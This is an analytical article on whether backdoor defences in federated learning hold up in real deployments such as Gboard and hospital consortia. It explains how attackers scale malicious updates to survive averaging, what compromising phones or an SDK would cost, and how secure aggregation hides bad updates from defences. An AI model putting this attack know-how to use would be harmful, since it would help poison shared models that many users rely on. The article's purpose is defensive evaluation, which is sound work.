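# Testing whether backdoor defences in federated learning would hold up in real deployments

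## Federated learning, backdoors and how defences are usually tested

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it is, on many phones or inside many organisations. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only its update, the resulting change to the model's parameters. A server combines the updates into a new shared model. Google proposed the method in 2017 and uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) also lists Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank as systems in use.

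By design, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check what they trained on. An attacker who controls a client can use its updates to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model works normally on everything else. In an example from *SoK*, a survey paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a self-driving car might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carries a certain sticker. Researchers have proposed many defences, but almost all the evidence for them comes from simulations in which one research group runs the server, the honest clients and the attacker on its own machines.

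### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. A round has four steps:

1. The server picks $K$ of the $N$ existing clients and sends them the current model, whose parameters are $\theta^t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and arrives at slightly different parameters $\theta_k^t$.
3. The client sends back the difference, $\Delta_k^t = \theta_k^t - \theta^t$. This is its update.
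4. The server combines the $K$ updates with a formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the old model.

The usual aggregation rule is an average, and the usual name for training this way is FedAvg:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \Delta_k^t$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size that the server sets, often simply 1, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. In the original version, which Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, write out, a client with more data counts for more: $w_k = n_k / \sum_c n_c$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds. Much of the backdoor literature uses equal weights, $w_k = 1/K$. The reason, according to Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, is that a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. (A slower variant,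 FedSGD, has each client send a single gradient step, computed on a sample of its data.)

A small example shows what averaging does to an attack. Take one parameter of the model and ten clients with equal weights. Nine honest clients each want to lower the parameter by 0.02. The tenth is malicious and wants to raise it by 0.50. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times (-0.02) + 0.50}{10} = +0.032$$

so the parameter moves in the attacker's direction, but by about a sixteenth of what the attacker wanted. There are a few ways round this dilution. The attacker can be patient and send the same push in every round it gets into. It can control more of the ten clients: with four of them the average becomes +0.188. Or it can exaggerate. An update of +5.18 moves the average by exactly 0.50, and an attack called model replacement works on this principle, scaling up a malicious update until it survives the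 averaging whole. And if the server weights clients by dataset size and believes what they report, a client that claims ten times as much data as anyone else gets about +0.25 without scaling anything.

The dilution continues after malicious updates stop, because honest clients keep training and their updates tend to gradually remove the backdoor.

How often an attacker takes part in a round depends heavily on the kind of federation, and the literature distinguishes two. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones, watches and similar devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions. The server selects a tiny fraction of them per round, so a single malicious phone among millions may never be selected. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, at most about a hundred, and all of them take part in every round. A malicious hospital in a federation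 of ten is therefore always present, with roughly a tenth of the weight.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training, and a backdoor is one form of it. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail on everything. A crude version is sign flipping, in which a malicious client computes an honest update and sends its negative to reverse training. If this works, the operator will soon notice that accuracy has collapsed. A backdoor is meant to leave accuracy unchanged, so the operator may not notice it.

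A trigger activates a backdoor. The trigger can be artificial, such as a white rectangle in the corner of an image, or a property that some inputs naturally have. Lachnit and Karame give the example of a model that misclassifies all pictures of green cars.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker can only change the client's data, and the client then trains on it as normal. BadNets, the classic method, adds a patch to some training images and relabels them as the class the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker runs the client's training and can send any update, scaled or otherwise altered. Backdoor attacks in federated learning often combine the two, and Zhang and colleagues call these hybrid attacks. They observe that pure model poisoning attacks are mostly untargeted, whereas data poisoning and hybrid attacks are typically targeted.

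Much of the work on "poisoning defences" tested only untargeted attacks. An untargeted update has to oppose the honest majority's updates on the main task, while a backdoor update can match them on nearly everything and differ only on inputs with the trigger. A defence that catches untargeted attacks may well miss backdoors, so results from untargeted tests can't be used as backdoor results.

Two measurements describe the outcome of a backdoor test. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model $f$ classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the backdoor itself. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, define it as

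$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(x \oplus g) = y^* \;\middle|\; y \neq y^* \,\right]$$

where $x \oplus g$ is a test input with the trigger $g$ added, $y$ is its true class and $y^*$ is the attacker's target class. The condition $y \neq y^*$ leaves out inputs that belong to the target class already. It looks like a technicality, but on a balanced dataset with ten classes an accurate model with no backdoor at all would score close to 10% if those inputs counted. The formula that Lachnit and Karame give for "backdoor accuracy", their name for the same idea, does not write the exclusion in, so anyone comparing low figures across papers needs to check.

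### What each family of defence looks for

Every defence relies on some signal that separates malicious updates, or a poisoned model, from honest ones.

Robust averages replace the plain mean with a statistic that one extreme value cannot shift far. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values of each parameter, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects, and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. In the example above, all three return −0.02 and the attack has no effect, because the nine honest clients send identical updates. Real clients have different data, so their updates will differ.

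Clipping and noise use only the size of an update. The server shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to blur what is left. With a limit of 0.50, the exaggerated update of 5.18 shrinks to 0.50 and the average shrinks to +0.032. Clipping limits how much any one client can affect the average in a round, but it doesn't identify the attacker.

Anomaly filters try to identify malicious clients and discard their updates. FLAME groups the updates into clusters, removes the outliers, then clips the rest and adds noise to them. DeepSight also clusters, but first inspects the submitted models for signs of what they were trained on. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones, scores the client by how far the actual update is from the prediction, and removes the group of clients with the worst scores.

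FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset, called the root data. The server trains on this data to get a reference update. It then gives each client a trust score based on how closely the direction of the client's update matches that of the reference, and rescales all client updates to the reference's length.

Some defences repair the model after training. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that they encode the backdoor, and then briefly retrains the model. FedRecover uses stored records of every client's past updates to estimate the model that training would have produced without the attackers, with only occasional new updates from clients. It needs a separate method to identify the attackers.

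Most of these methods need to see each client's update separately, which some deployments prevent by design. They also seem to be little used outside research. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compiled the features of 14 platforms and simulators from companies and universities. Plain averaging is the common default, and only three of the 14 list any protection against poisoning, which is always Krum or a related method. Operators may run defences that their software's feature list omits. Still, there is little record of these defences in operation, so the evidence for them has to come mostly from simulations.

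### A typical simulated test

The standard experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 training images. *BackFed*, a benchmark that Dao and colleagues built to standardise backdoor tests, uses representative settings.

The experimenters deliberately divide the images unevenly among 100 simulated clients, with an average of 500 each. They draw each client's share of each class at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the split is. A low value leaves some clients with many trucks and hardly any cats, while a high value gives all clients a similar mix. Dao and colleagues use 0.5. The model is ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the server samples ten clients per round.

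The attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, so random sampling picks one malicious client per round on average, as in the worked example. The attack begins only after the model has converged. Whenever the server picks a malicious client, that client stamps a 5-by-5-pixel patch, covering about 2% of the picture, on 20 of every 64 training images and changes their labels to the target class. The attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without any attacker to test whether the backdoor persists. The experimenters run the whole experiment with plain averaging and again with each defence, then compare the results. A good defence brings the ASR close to zero and barely lowers clean accuracy.

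Very similar settings are common in the literature. *FedBAP* (2025), a defence paper, reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious and 10% sampled per round, and an $\alpha$ of 0.9. For attacks, Lachnit and Karame tabulated the settings of 15 papers from leading conferences, all with public code. Five use exactly 100 clients with ten per round. The largest population in the table is 1,000 clients, but the table gives the CIFAR-10 configuration for any paper that used several datasets, so some papers may have used larger populations on other datasets.

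CIFAR-10 is not divided into clients, and *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026), a systematic review, uses 100 simply because earlier studies did. Following this convention takes little compute and helps newcomers compare their results with older ones, but the results are only partly comparable because other settings vary. Dao and colleagues found that papers use values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.9 and disagree over whether baseline FedAvg uses equal weights. The simulated attackers also differ, striking once, at fixed intervals or in every round of a window. Dao and colleagues also report that most attack code adds the trigger after the software has normalised the image, which an attacker holding a sticker in front of a camera could not do.

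### What fifty defence papers tested

Khan and colleagues made the broadest count of these habits, reviewing 50 papers from leading venues on defences against poisoning in general.

| Choice in the evaluation | Share of the 50 papers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | about 30% | The task is so easy that attacks do little damage whatever the defence |
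| Gave clients identically distributed data | about 50% | Honest updates resemble one another, and a malicious one stands out |
| Trained with FedSGD | about 40% | Slow convergence gives the attacker more rounds to work in |
| Used a cross-device setting | 24% | The other papers have no test at the scale of phones |
| Used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | about 40% | Earlier work had already found these attacks weak |
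| Reported results for individual clients | 4% | A good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly |

Most of these choices make a defence look more effective than it is. FedSGD instead makes the undefended system look more fragile than it needs to be, which makes a new defence look more necessary.

According to the 2025 abstract, about 30% of the papers use MNIST "solely". An earlier workshop version by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, states that 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, and that a few of those also used other datasets. The earlier, milder wording is probably the accurate one, but the concern about relying on MNIST is sound either way. In the workshop paper's test, an untargeted attack by 20% of clients reduced accuracy with the trimmed mean by two points on MNIST and 32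 on CIFAR-10.

The workshop version also states that it concentrates on defences against untargeted poisoning, because most defences aim at that. Its tally of attacks includes backdoors, but the percentages do not measure backdoor evaluations specifically. They also probably describe the literature only up to about 2023, since the 2023 review covered the preceding five years and the 2025 paper repeats the review's percentages wherever the two overlap.

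Lian and colleagues made a later, narrower count. They looked at 15 papers from 2021 to 2025, eleven on defences and four on attacks, that use the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) as a baseline. In DBA, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. Eight of the 15 papers don't say whether the malicious clients were forced into rounds or sampled like the other clients, and four don't say how many there were. None reports whether a single piece of the trigger still works after the defence is applied. Lian and colleagues chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the fractions don't extend to the whole field. They do show that recent papers at good venues can omit settings needed to repeat the test. In a September 2026 survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, P V, Gupta and colleagues make the same complaint without a count. They say that datasets, partitions,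 attack settings and metrics differ so much between papers that it is hard to judge how any method would do in practice.

### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A test supports claims only about conditions similar to its own, and the typical backdoor test resembles very few deployments. In the others, a defence could work better or worse than it did in the test.

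Khan and colleagues worry that easy data and weak attacks create a false sense of security by making defences look better than they are. Chen and colleagues, who tested both untargeted attacks and backdoors on image, text and tabular data, conclude that idealised experiments often overstate the danger, because they guarantee the attacker a place in every round or give it control of a large share of the clients. Both can be right, since they are discussing different parts of the set-up. A single paper can combine easy data with an unrealistically well-placed attacker, in which case readers cannot tell from the published number which had the larger effect.

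Training settings that seem minor can matter as much as the obvious ones. Lachnit and Karame noticed that the published experiments for A3FL, a strong backdoor attack, sharply cut the honest clients' learning rate just as the attack began. The learning rate sets the size of the steps a client takes in training, so the cut left honest clients doing less to counteract the attack. When Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with a constant rate and no defence, its average success after the attack window fell by about 42%, and clean accuracy fell by up to 9.7%. Any test of a defence under the original schedule would therefore have partly measured the effect of the schedule.

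Even the ranking of defences can depend on how data is distributed across clients. *BackDFL* (2026) is a backdoor benchmark for decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models without a central server. With identically distributed data, Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that keeps several updates) and a method called DFL-Dual let slightly fewer backdoors through than FLAME. With uneven data, both lost that lead, and Multi-Krum was among the defences that worsened most. This fits Multi-Krum's design, which uses an update's closeness to the others as a sign of honesty, because honest clients with different data produce updates that are further apart.

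How a defence works gives some guidance about which deployment conditions a test should match, since it would be unreasonable to demand that it match all of them. A test of a median or Krum should match how much honest clients differ from one another. A test of clipping should match the number of malicious updates that reach the server in one round. FLDetector needs the same clients to return often enough to build up a history, which hospitals do and phones mostly don't.

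## Describing the deployment before testing

To match a test to a deployment, an evaluator should write a description of the deployment before the first experiment. Afterwards, it is tempting to describe the deployment so that it resembles the test. A page is usually enough to cover the clients, how many of them train per round and for how long, the task and the model, what the server can see, who could attack, what access they would use, and how much money and effort the attack would take. The evaluator should mark each entry as the operator's measurement, an estimate or a guess.

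Two cases show what a completed description looks like. The first is Google's Gboard keyboard, with figures from *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The second is a hospital consortium. Most of its figures come from *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026), by Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, who built the FLIP platform, ran it between a British and a Thai site, and compared it with other medical federations. The consortium's training length comes from *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a study of patient-record models using data from three institutions.

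| Entry | Mobile keyboard | Hospital consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Android phones, an estimated 0.83 to 16.6 million per model | Hospitals, 2 to 71 in live training |
| Clients per round | At least 6,500 | Normally all |
| Length of training | 530 to 3,600 rounds | Little gain after 5 to 10 rounds |
| Task and model | Next-word prediction, 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters | Mostly outlining or classifying findings on scans |
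| What the server sees | Each phone's update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Each hospital's update, patient counts, training metrics and logs |
| Possible attackers and their access | Phone owners, through what they type; anyone who has taken over phones, through the updates; insiders at the app's maker | Hospital staff, through the data or the local machine; researchers who submit training code; whoever controls the server |
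| Cost to the attacker | Phones or a botnet, plus engineers | Little equipment, but dismissal and legal liability if caught |

### The keyboard

Google trains a separate Gboard model for each combination of language and country, so each model has its own population of phones. Xu and colleagues explain that phones come and go too much for Google to count these populations exactly. They estimate 0.83 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal, 3.24 million for German in Germany, and 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. An evaluator without such figures could start from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), which lists typical cross-device sizes of a million to ten billion devices in total and 50 to 5,000 per round. These ranges are only a rough guide, since the population for Portugal is just below the first and Gboard's 6,500 phones per round are above the second.

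Many available phones never train. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese Gboard model that Google trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Google's servers detected 35.5 million available phones, meaning phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a job, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The server was also more likely to pick phones that were available often, or when few others were. An attacker can meet both conditions by leaving its phones on a charger.

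Two of Gboard's rules, a timer and a limit on the size of updates, look as if they would restrain a malicious phone. The timer keeps a phone from training again too soon, for between 48 and 144 hours in the 2023 models. With the Portuguese model, no phone took part more than eight times in 530 rounds. The size limit is part of differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one phone's data can influence the model. Each update is clipped to a fixed length, and the server adds noise to the combined result. The timer runs on the phone, and the clipping does too in the algorithm that Xu and colleagues publish. They extend their privacy guarantee only to "well-behaved clients". An attacker-controlled phone could presumably ignore both rules unless the server checks them again, so the evaluator should ask the operator whether it does.

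The baseline should also include the noise and the clipping done by honest phones. Gboard already has the protection these provide, so comparing a new defence with plain averaging would overstate how much protection the defence adds.

What Google's server can see has varied between Gboard models. Xu and colleagues describe more than twenty models, two of which (English in the United States and Spanish in Spain) used secure aggregation, which shows the server only the combined update. The description of the deployment should therefore name the specific model, not just "Gboard".

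The description of the deployment should also carry a date, because systems change. Daly and colleagues present a newer Gboard system in which phones no longer train the model. Each phone uploads its training data once, in encrypted form, and Google's servers do the training inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Both systems trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each, or about 19.5 million in total, so a contributing phone's data was used 2.3 times on average under the old system and 1.1 times under the new one.

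The redesign changes which attacks are worth testing. A phone that computes no update has nothing to scale up, so model replacement would probably be the wrong attack to simulate, but a phone could still upload false typing data. This is an inference from the design, since Daly and colleagues do not discuss poisoning of their system. The new design may even help attackers slightly, because they can read the training program in the public log where Google publishes it for phones and outside auditors to check. The log does not include any settings that Google loads while the program runs.

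Apple has published less about its live training. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that chooses which app should handle a request to Apple's virtual assistant. In simulations with 1,000 to 150,000 devices per round, 5,000 to 10,000 worked well, but the paper doesn't give the number per round for the live training. In place of the number of devices with usable data, it has the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER", apparently a placeholder that nobody filled in. It does mention about 15 million devices, but those took part in a two-week trial of the finished model and may not have trained it. A description of this system should therefore leave the population and round size blank. It can include the source of the training labels, which is users' own choices of app, so a user could poison the data without any technical skill.

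### The hospital consortium

The number of clients in a hospital project is easy to overstate, because the project may have installed its software at many more sites than have ever trained a model together. RACOON, a German radiology network, has its platform at all 38 university hospitals, but Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that its published federated training used six of them, with 582 lung scans. CODA, in Québec, runs at eight hospitals, but its demonstration of federated learning simulated four sites with a single dataset. FeTS is the clear exception, as it trained a model to outline structures on MRI scans at 71 sites with 6,314 cases.

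The attacker's share changes accordingly. One malicious member is 1.4% of 71 hospitals, 2.6% of 38, 17% of six and half of two, and two is the number of sites in FLIP's own live run. (These are shares of the members, and weighting by dataset size would change them.)

Training in these federations can be very short. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports results from ten rounds with between 3 and 50 sites, and in the patient-record study the gains tapered off after five to ten rounds. A malicious hospital would have far fewer rounds to attack in than the 300 in the BackFed benchmark. The evaluator may have no close precedent to copy, since live deployments are rare. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 healthcare studies in which only ten reported real-world use, and *Real-world federated learning in radiology* likewise describes most of the research as simulated.

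The entry on access needs the most care, because parties other than the hospitals can influence the model. In FLIP, a researcher uploads the training code, and each hospital's data access committee decides whether to run it. A harmful upload that every committee approved would run at every hospital, so the system's security depends partly on the approval step. In a release of 29 September 2026, the developers tightened this step so that an administrator of the central hub can no longer record an approval on a hospital's behalf. The run between Britain and Thailand took place before that change.

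The route an update travels can also matter. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a live project between Utrecht and Heidelberg in which firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the two centres passed model weights through a cloud storage service. Unless the software verifies the files, anyone who can write to that storage could replace an honest hospital's update. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* lists research institutes and two companies among RACOON's members, alongside the radiology departments. The description should record which of a consortium's partners can change the software at the hospitals, whether or not they hold patient data.

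### How many clients an attacker could control

The fraction of compromised clients is the hardest entry to fill in, because a competent attacker hides. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) tried to set realistic limits. They found that earlier work on untargeted poisoning had assumed that the attacker controls 20 to 50% of clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. For cross-device systems, they consider it practical to compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into the phone itself.

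Shejwalkar and colleagues justify such low limits by the attacker's costs. To send crafted updates, an attacker needs phones. It could buy them, at about $25 each, and root them, which removes the operating system's restrictions. It could rent a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, as long as the botnet comes with administrator access and nobody has noticed it. Or it could build a botnet by compromising a popular app or a software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code that many apps include. It then has to stay hidden from anti-malware software and from Android's checks for tampered devices. It may also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working whenever the operator changes the app or the training job. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such engineers could instead profit directly by stealing login details or committing bank fraud.

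The cost argument is a strong case against 25% but a much weaker one for 0.01%, because nothing in it produces that particular number. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their ranges from earlier publications and from discussion among experts in federated learning. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research, so they were well placed to know one company's systems. Other researchers use "practical" quite differently. Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) also say they follow production settings in *BadSampler*, which presents another untargeted attack, but they allow up to 10%.

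A percentage also hides how small the attacker's task becomes when the population is small. The billion Gboard installations do not train one model together. Applied to the populations that Xu and colleagues estimated, at $25 per phone, the limits look like this:

| Population | 0.01% | Price of that many phones | 0.1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Portugal, 0.83 million | 83 | about $2,100 | 830 | 207,500 |
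| German in Germany, 3.24 million | 324 | $8,100 | 3,240 | 810,000 |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 16.6 million | 1,660 | $41,500 | 16,600 | 4.15 million |
| All of Gboard, about 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 1 million | 250 million |

The attack would cost more than the price of the phones, because the attacker would also have to root them, keep them online, make them look like phones in Portugal and pay the engineers. But the hardware for 1% of the Portuguese population would cost about $207,500, which a company or a government could afford. The price of phones therefore does not limit an attacker to 0.01% of a small language's population. For a keyboard, it seems reasonable to enter a range, perhaps 0.01% to 1%, and to state the number of phones at each end.

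The typical simulation has 100 clients, so it cannot represent most of that range. The smallest attacker it can simulate is one client, or 1% of the total, which is a hundred times the 0.01% limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Representing 0.01% takes at least 10,000 clients.

These limits apply to backdoors as well, because rooting a phone is equally hard whatever the attacker wants to do with it. The same paper's accuracy results do not apply to backdoors, because they come from untargeted attacks. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. With robust aggregation rules, the loss stayed under 1% in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences with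 little overhead are enough for production systems. The ten-point loss from 0.01% of clients is surprisingly large for a system they call highly robust, though it occurred without any defence.

### Attackers that the cost argument may miss

Fake clients are cheaper than phones, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep them out. They argue that if somebody managed to run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning at all. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that the checks work. An attacker targeting the Portuguese keyboard would need hundreds of fake phones, or a few thousand. The description should include the check that a client must pass before it can train, and who has tried to get past it.

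Shejwalkar and colleagues list a compromised SDK as one way to build a botnet. An attacker who buys phones pays for each one, but breaking into an SDK is mostly a single expense. The number of phones it yields depends on how many apps include the SDK, whether the phones have an unpatched security hole that lets code in one app reach another, and how soon somebody notices. Shejwalkar and colleagues would presumably answer with their point about motive, that an attacker with that much access has easier ways to make money, or could change how the app behaves on the hijacked phones. This is convincing for a thief but less so for someone who wants to influence what other people's keyboards suggest, because changing the app affects only the phones the attacker already controls, while a backdoor reaches every phone that receives the model.

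They think an attacker with a double-digit share is more likely to be an insider at the company that makes the app. They set this case aside because such a person could probably control the server too. No defence that runs on the server can stop whoever controls it, so it makes sense to leave this attacker out of the test. The written description should still mention the attacker, or readers may assume that the defence covers this case. The defence would matter against an insider who can alter the app's code but not the server's, since that person could still corrupt a great many clients.

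Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely at hospitals and banks because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. The maintenance is less certain than the contracts. When Garcia-Dias and colleagues examined public code repositories in September 2026, they judged four of eight federated learning engines to be no longer viable as open-source projects. The repository of FeTS, the 71-site federation, had been dormant since 2023. Individual hospitals may well maintain their own copies, but this still needs to be checked at each site before a description of the deployment includes it.

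The same survey mentions an August 2026 security advisory about a client component that works with six of those engines. According to the advisory, an attacker who has taken over the server could run code on the clients' machines. In a consortium with that flaw, one break-in at the server could compromise all the members at once, and a test with one malicious hospital would not cover that risk.

Professionals also miss some faults in the data. FLIP's developers found that a mistake in image preparation had fed a model sideways X-rays. Every reported metric fell, but the software raised no error. A backdoor would be even harder to notice because it does not lower such metrics.

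The limits of 0.01% and 0.1% are for cross-device systems and don't apply to small consortia. In a federation of six hospitals, a single malicious member is 17% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning "completely ineffective" in cross-silo learning, even with plain averaging, but they tested untargeted attacks in a simulation with 50 clients, where one client was 2%. For a consortium, the evaluator should enter the number of malicious members instead of a percentage. One is the minimum worth testing, and two make sense where, for example, the same company runs the computers of two hospitals.

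Records of real attacks would be better evidence than any of these arguments. Shejwalkar and colleagues reason from costs and expert opinion, while the papers on Gboard, Apple's assistant and FLIP cover privacy, accuracy and governance rather than attacks on those systems. None of this work establishes whether anyone has ever planted a backdoor in a live federated system. The lack of reported attacks in these papers is weak evidence that there have been none, because a successful backdoor does not affect ordinary accuracy, and under secure aggregation the operator could not trace a suspicious update to a particular phone. Unless the operator has searched for backdoors and can explain how, the entry for past attacks should be "unknown".

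## Checking whether the defence could run there

A simulation can give a defence access to everything on the experimenter's machine, including information that no operator would have. So before running any simulation, the evaluator should compare what the defence needs with the description of the deployment. A defence that needs information the server never receives can't run there, however well it performs in simulation.

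| Defence | What the server must see | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Median, FLAME, DeepSight | Each client's update | Nothing unusual |
| Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | Each client's update | The number of malicious clients in the round |
| FLTrust | Each client's update | Root data |
| FLDetector | Each client's update and identity | The same clients, round after round |
| FedRecover | Every update since training began | Storage, a list of the attackers, and clients that can be called back |
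| Norm bound (a limit on each update's length) | Each update's length, or proof that it is within the limit | A well-chosen limit |
| CRFL (clips the combined model and adds noise) | Only the combined update | Extra memory on the clients |
| Fine-pruning | Only the finished model | Clean data |
| FL-WBC (honest clients disturb the parameters where an attack would show most) | Only the combined update | Extra work on the devices |

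### How secure aggregation hides the evidence

Most of these defences need each client's update, and secure aggregation exists to keep the server from seeing it. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, describe the usual method. Each client $k$ adds a random mask $r_k$ to its update $\Delta_k$ and sends only the masked version, $y_k = \Delta_k + r_k$, which looks like random numbers. (The arithmetic wraps around at a large number $q$, as hours do on a clock.) The clients then help the server to learn the sum of the masks, but no single mask, and the server subtracts it:

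$$\sum_k y_k - \sum_k r_k = \sum_k \Delta_k \pmod q$$

In the first example, nine of the ten clients send −0.02 and the attacker sends +0.50. The server obtains only the sum, 0.32. Ten clients that each sent 0.032 would produce the same sum, so the server cannot use it to recover the median or detect the outlier. Cryptography can in principle compute a median on hidden values, but Lycklama and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive because it would take general-purpose secure computation among all the clients.

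Secure aggregation also does not stop bad updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality. The attacker can still send +5.18 instead of +0.50, and the server can no longer see that one update is ten times too large.

Most published backdoor tests assume that the server can see individual updates. Dao and colleagues state that the server in their benchmark has full access to unencoded updates. Lian and colleagues list the defences tested in 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks, and at least 13 of those studies used a defence that examines or compares individual updates. Results for such defences don't apply to a deployment with secure aggregation unless someone finds another way to run the same defence.

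### Defences that remain possible

Having the phones clip their own updates adds the least overhead, almost none, but a malicious phone can skip this step. RoFL uses a stronger version in which each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

Lycklama and colleagues also tested such a limit against backdoor attacks. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 clients, with 30 taking part per round, and CIFAR-10 divided among 100 clients, with 40 per round. Without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling up its update. A suitable limit prevented this, and it also stopped an attacker who took part in every round when the targets were common inputs such as ordinary sevens.

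The limit protected rare inputs less well. Even with it in place, an attacker present in every round made the model misread European-style sevens half the time after 75 rounds, and mistake Southwest Airlines planes for trucks half the time after 500. Common images behaved like rare ones when an artificial pixel pattern was added, so the standard patch trigger is also one of the harder cases to defend against.

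Lycklama and colleagues reply that an attacker is unlikely to be picked round after round in a large federation, but that depends on the size of the rounds. An attacker with 0.1% of the Portuguese keyboard's phones would have six or seven in an average round of 6,500, and would miss very few rounds. Its share of each round would be about a thirtieth of the attacker's share in their digit test, though, and only a simulation can show whether that is enough for the attack to work.

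The limit has to be chosen carefully because honest updates shrink as the model converges. Lycklama and colleagues set it to 1.5 times the median length that clients report. Clients could lie about their lengths, but the median is robust to this as long as fewer than half do. The server learns each reported length, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

The proofs take a lot of computing time and bandwidth. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, present one of the more efficient systems and measure its running time and upload sizes, but not its effect on accuracy or backdoors. On one thread of an Apple M4 processor, a client needed about 1.1 seconds and a 166-kilobyte upload for an update of roughly 1,000 values, and 15 seconds and 660 kilobytes for one of 16,000. A complete aggregation with 1,000 simulated clients took 37 to 55 seconds, most of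 it spent waiting for replies.

Gboard's models have 2.4 to 4.4 million parameters. If computing time and upload size keep growing in proportion to the length of the update, as they roughly do over the range Ma and colleagues measured, each phone would need about 40 to 70 minutes on that same processor and would upload 77 to 141 megabytes. A phone charging overnight might manage this. But the published settings stop at 5,000 clients per round and limit each value in an update to a whole number from −6 to 6, so a keyboard would need a redesigned system. Ma and colleagues put very large models, such as chatbots, out of scope. Lycklama and colleagues claim that RoFL scales to the model sizes of real deployments, but an evaluator should ask for timings at the exact size in question.

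The response to a failed proof also matters. Ma and colleagues say that several earlier systems, including RoFL, must abandon the whole sum once they detect cheating, but Lycklama and colleagues, who developed RoFL, say their server discards that client's input. If Ma and colleagues are right, a few malicious phones could halt training. Using two or more independent servers makes the checks faster, but the servers must not collude, which is hard to guarantee when one company owns them all.

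Recent work tries to bring the filters themselves back:

- *ByzSFL* (2025) moves FLTrust's check to the client, which calculates its own weight in the average and proves that it did so correctly.
- *FORTA* (2025) describes methods that compute the distances between hidden updates, which is all that a rule like Krum needs. The attacks it has in mind are untargeted.
- *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients commit cryptographically to every value of their update and to its original length. It also suggests a type of signature that would expose a client submitting twice in a round.

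Each of these restores one particular check, so an evaluator should simulate that check and not the general idea of robust secure aggregation.

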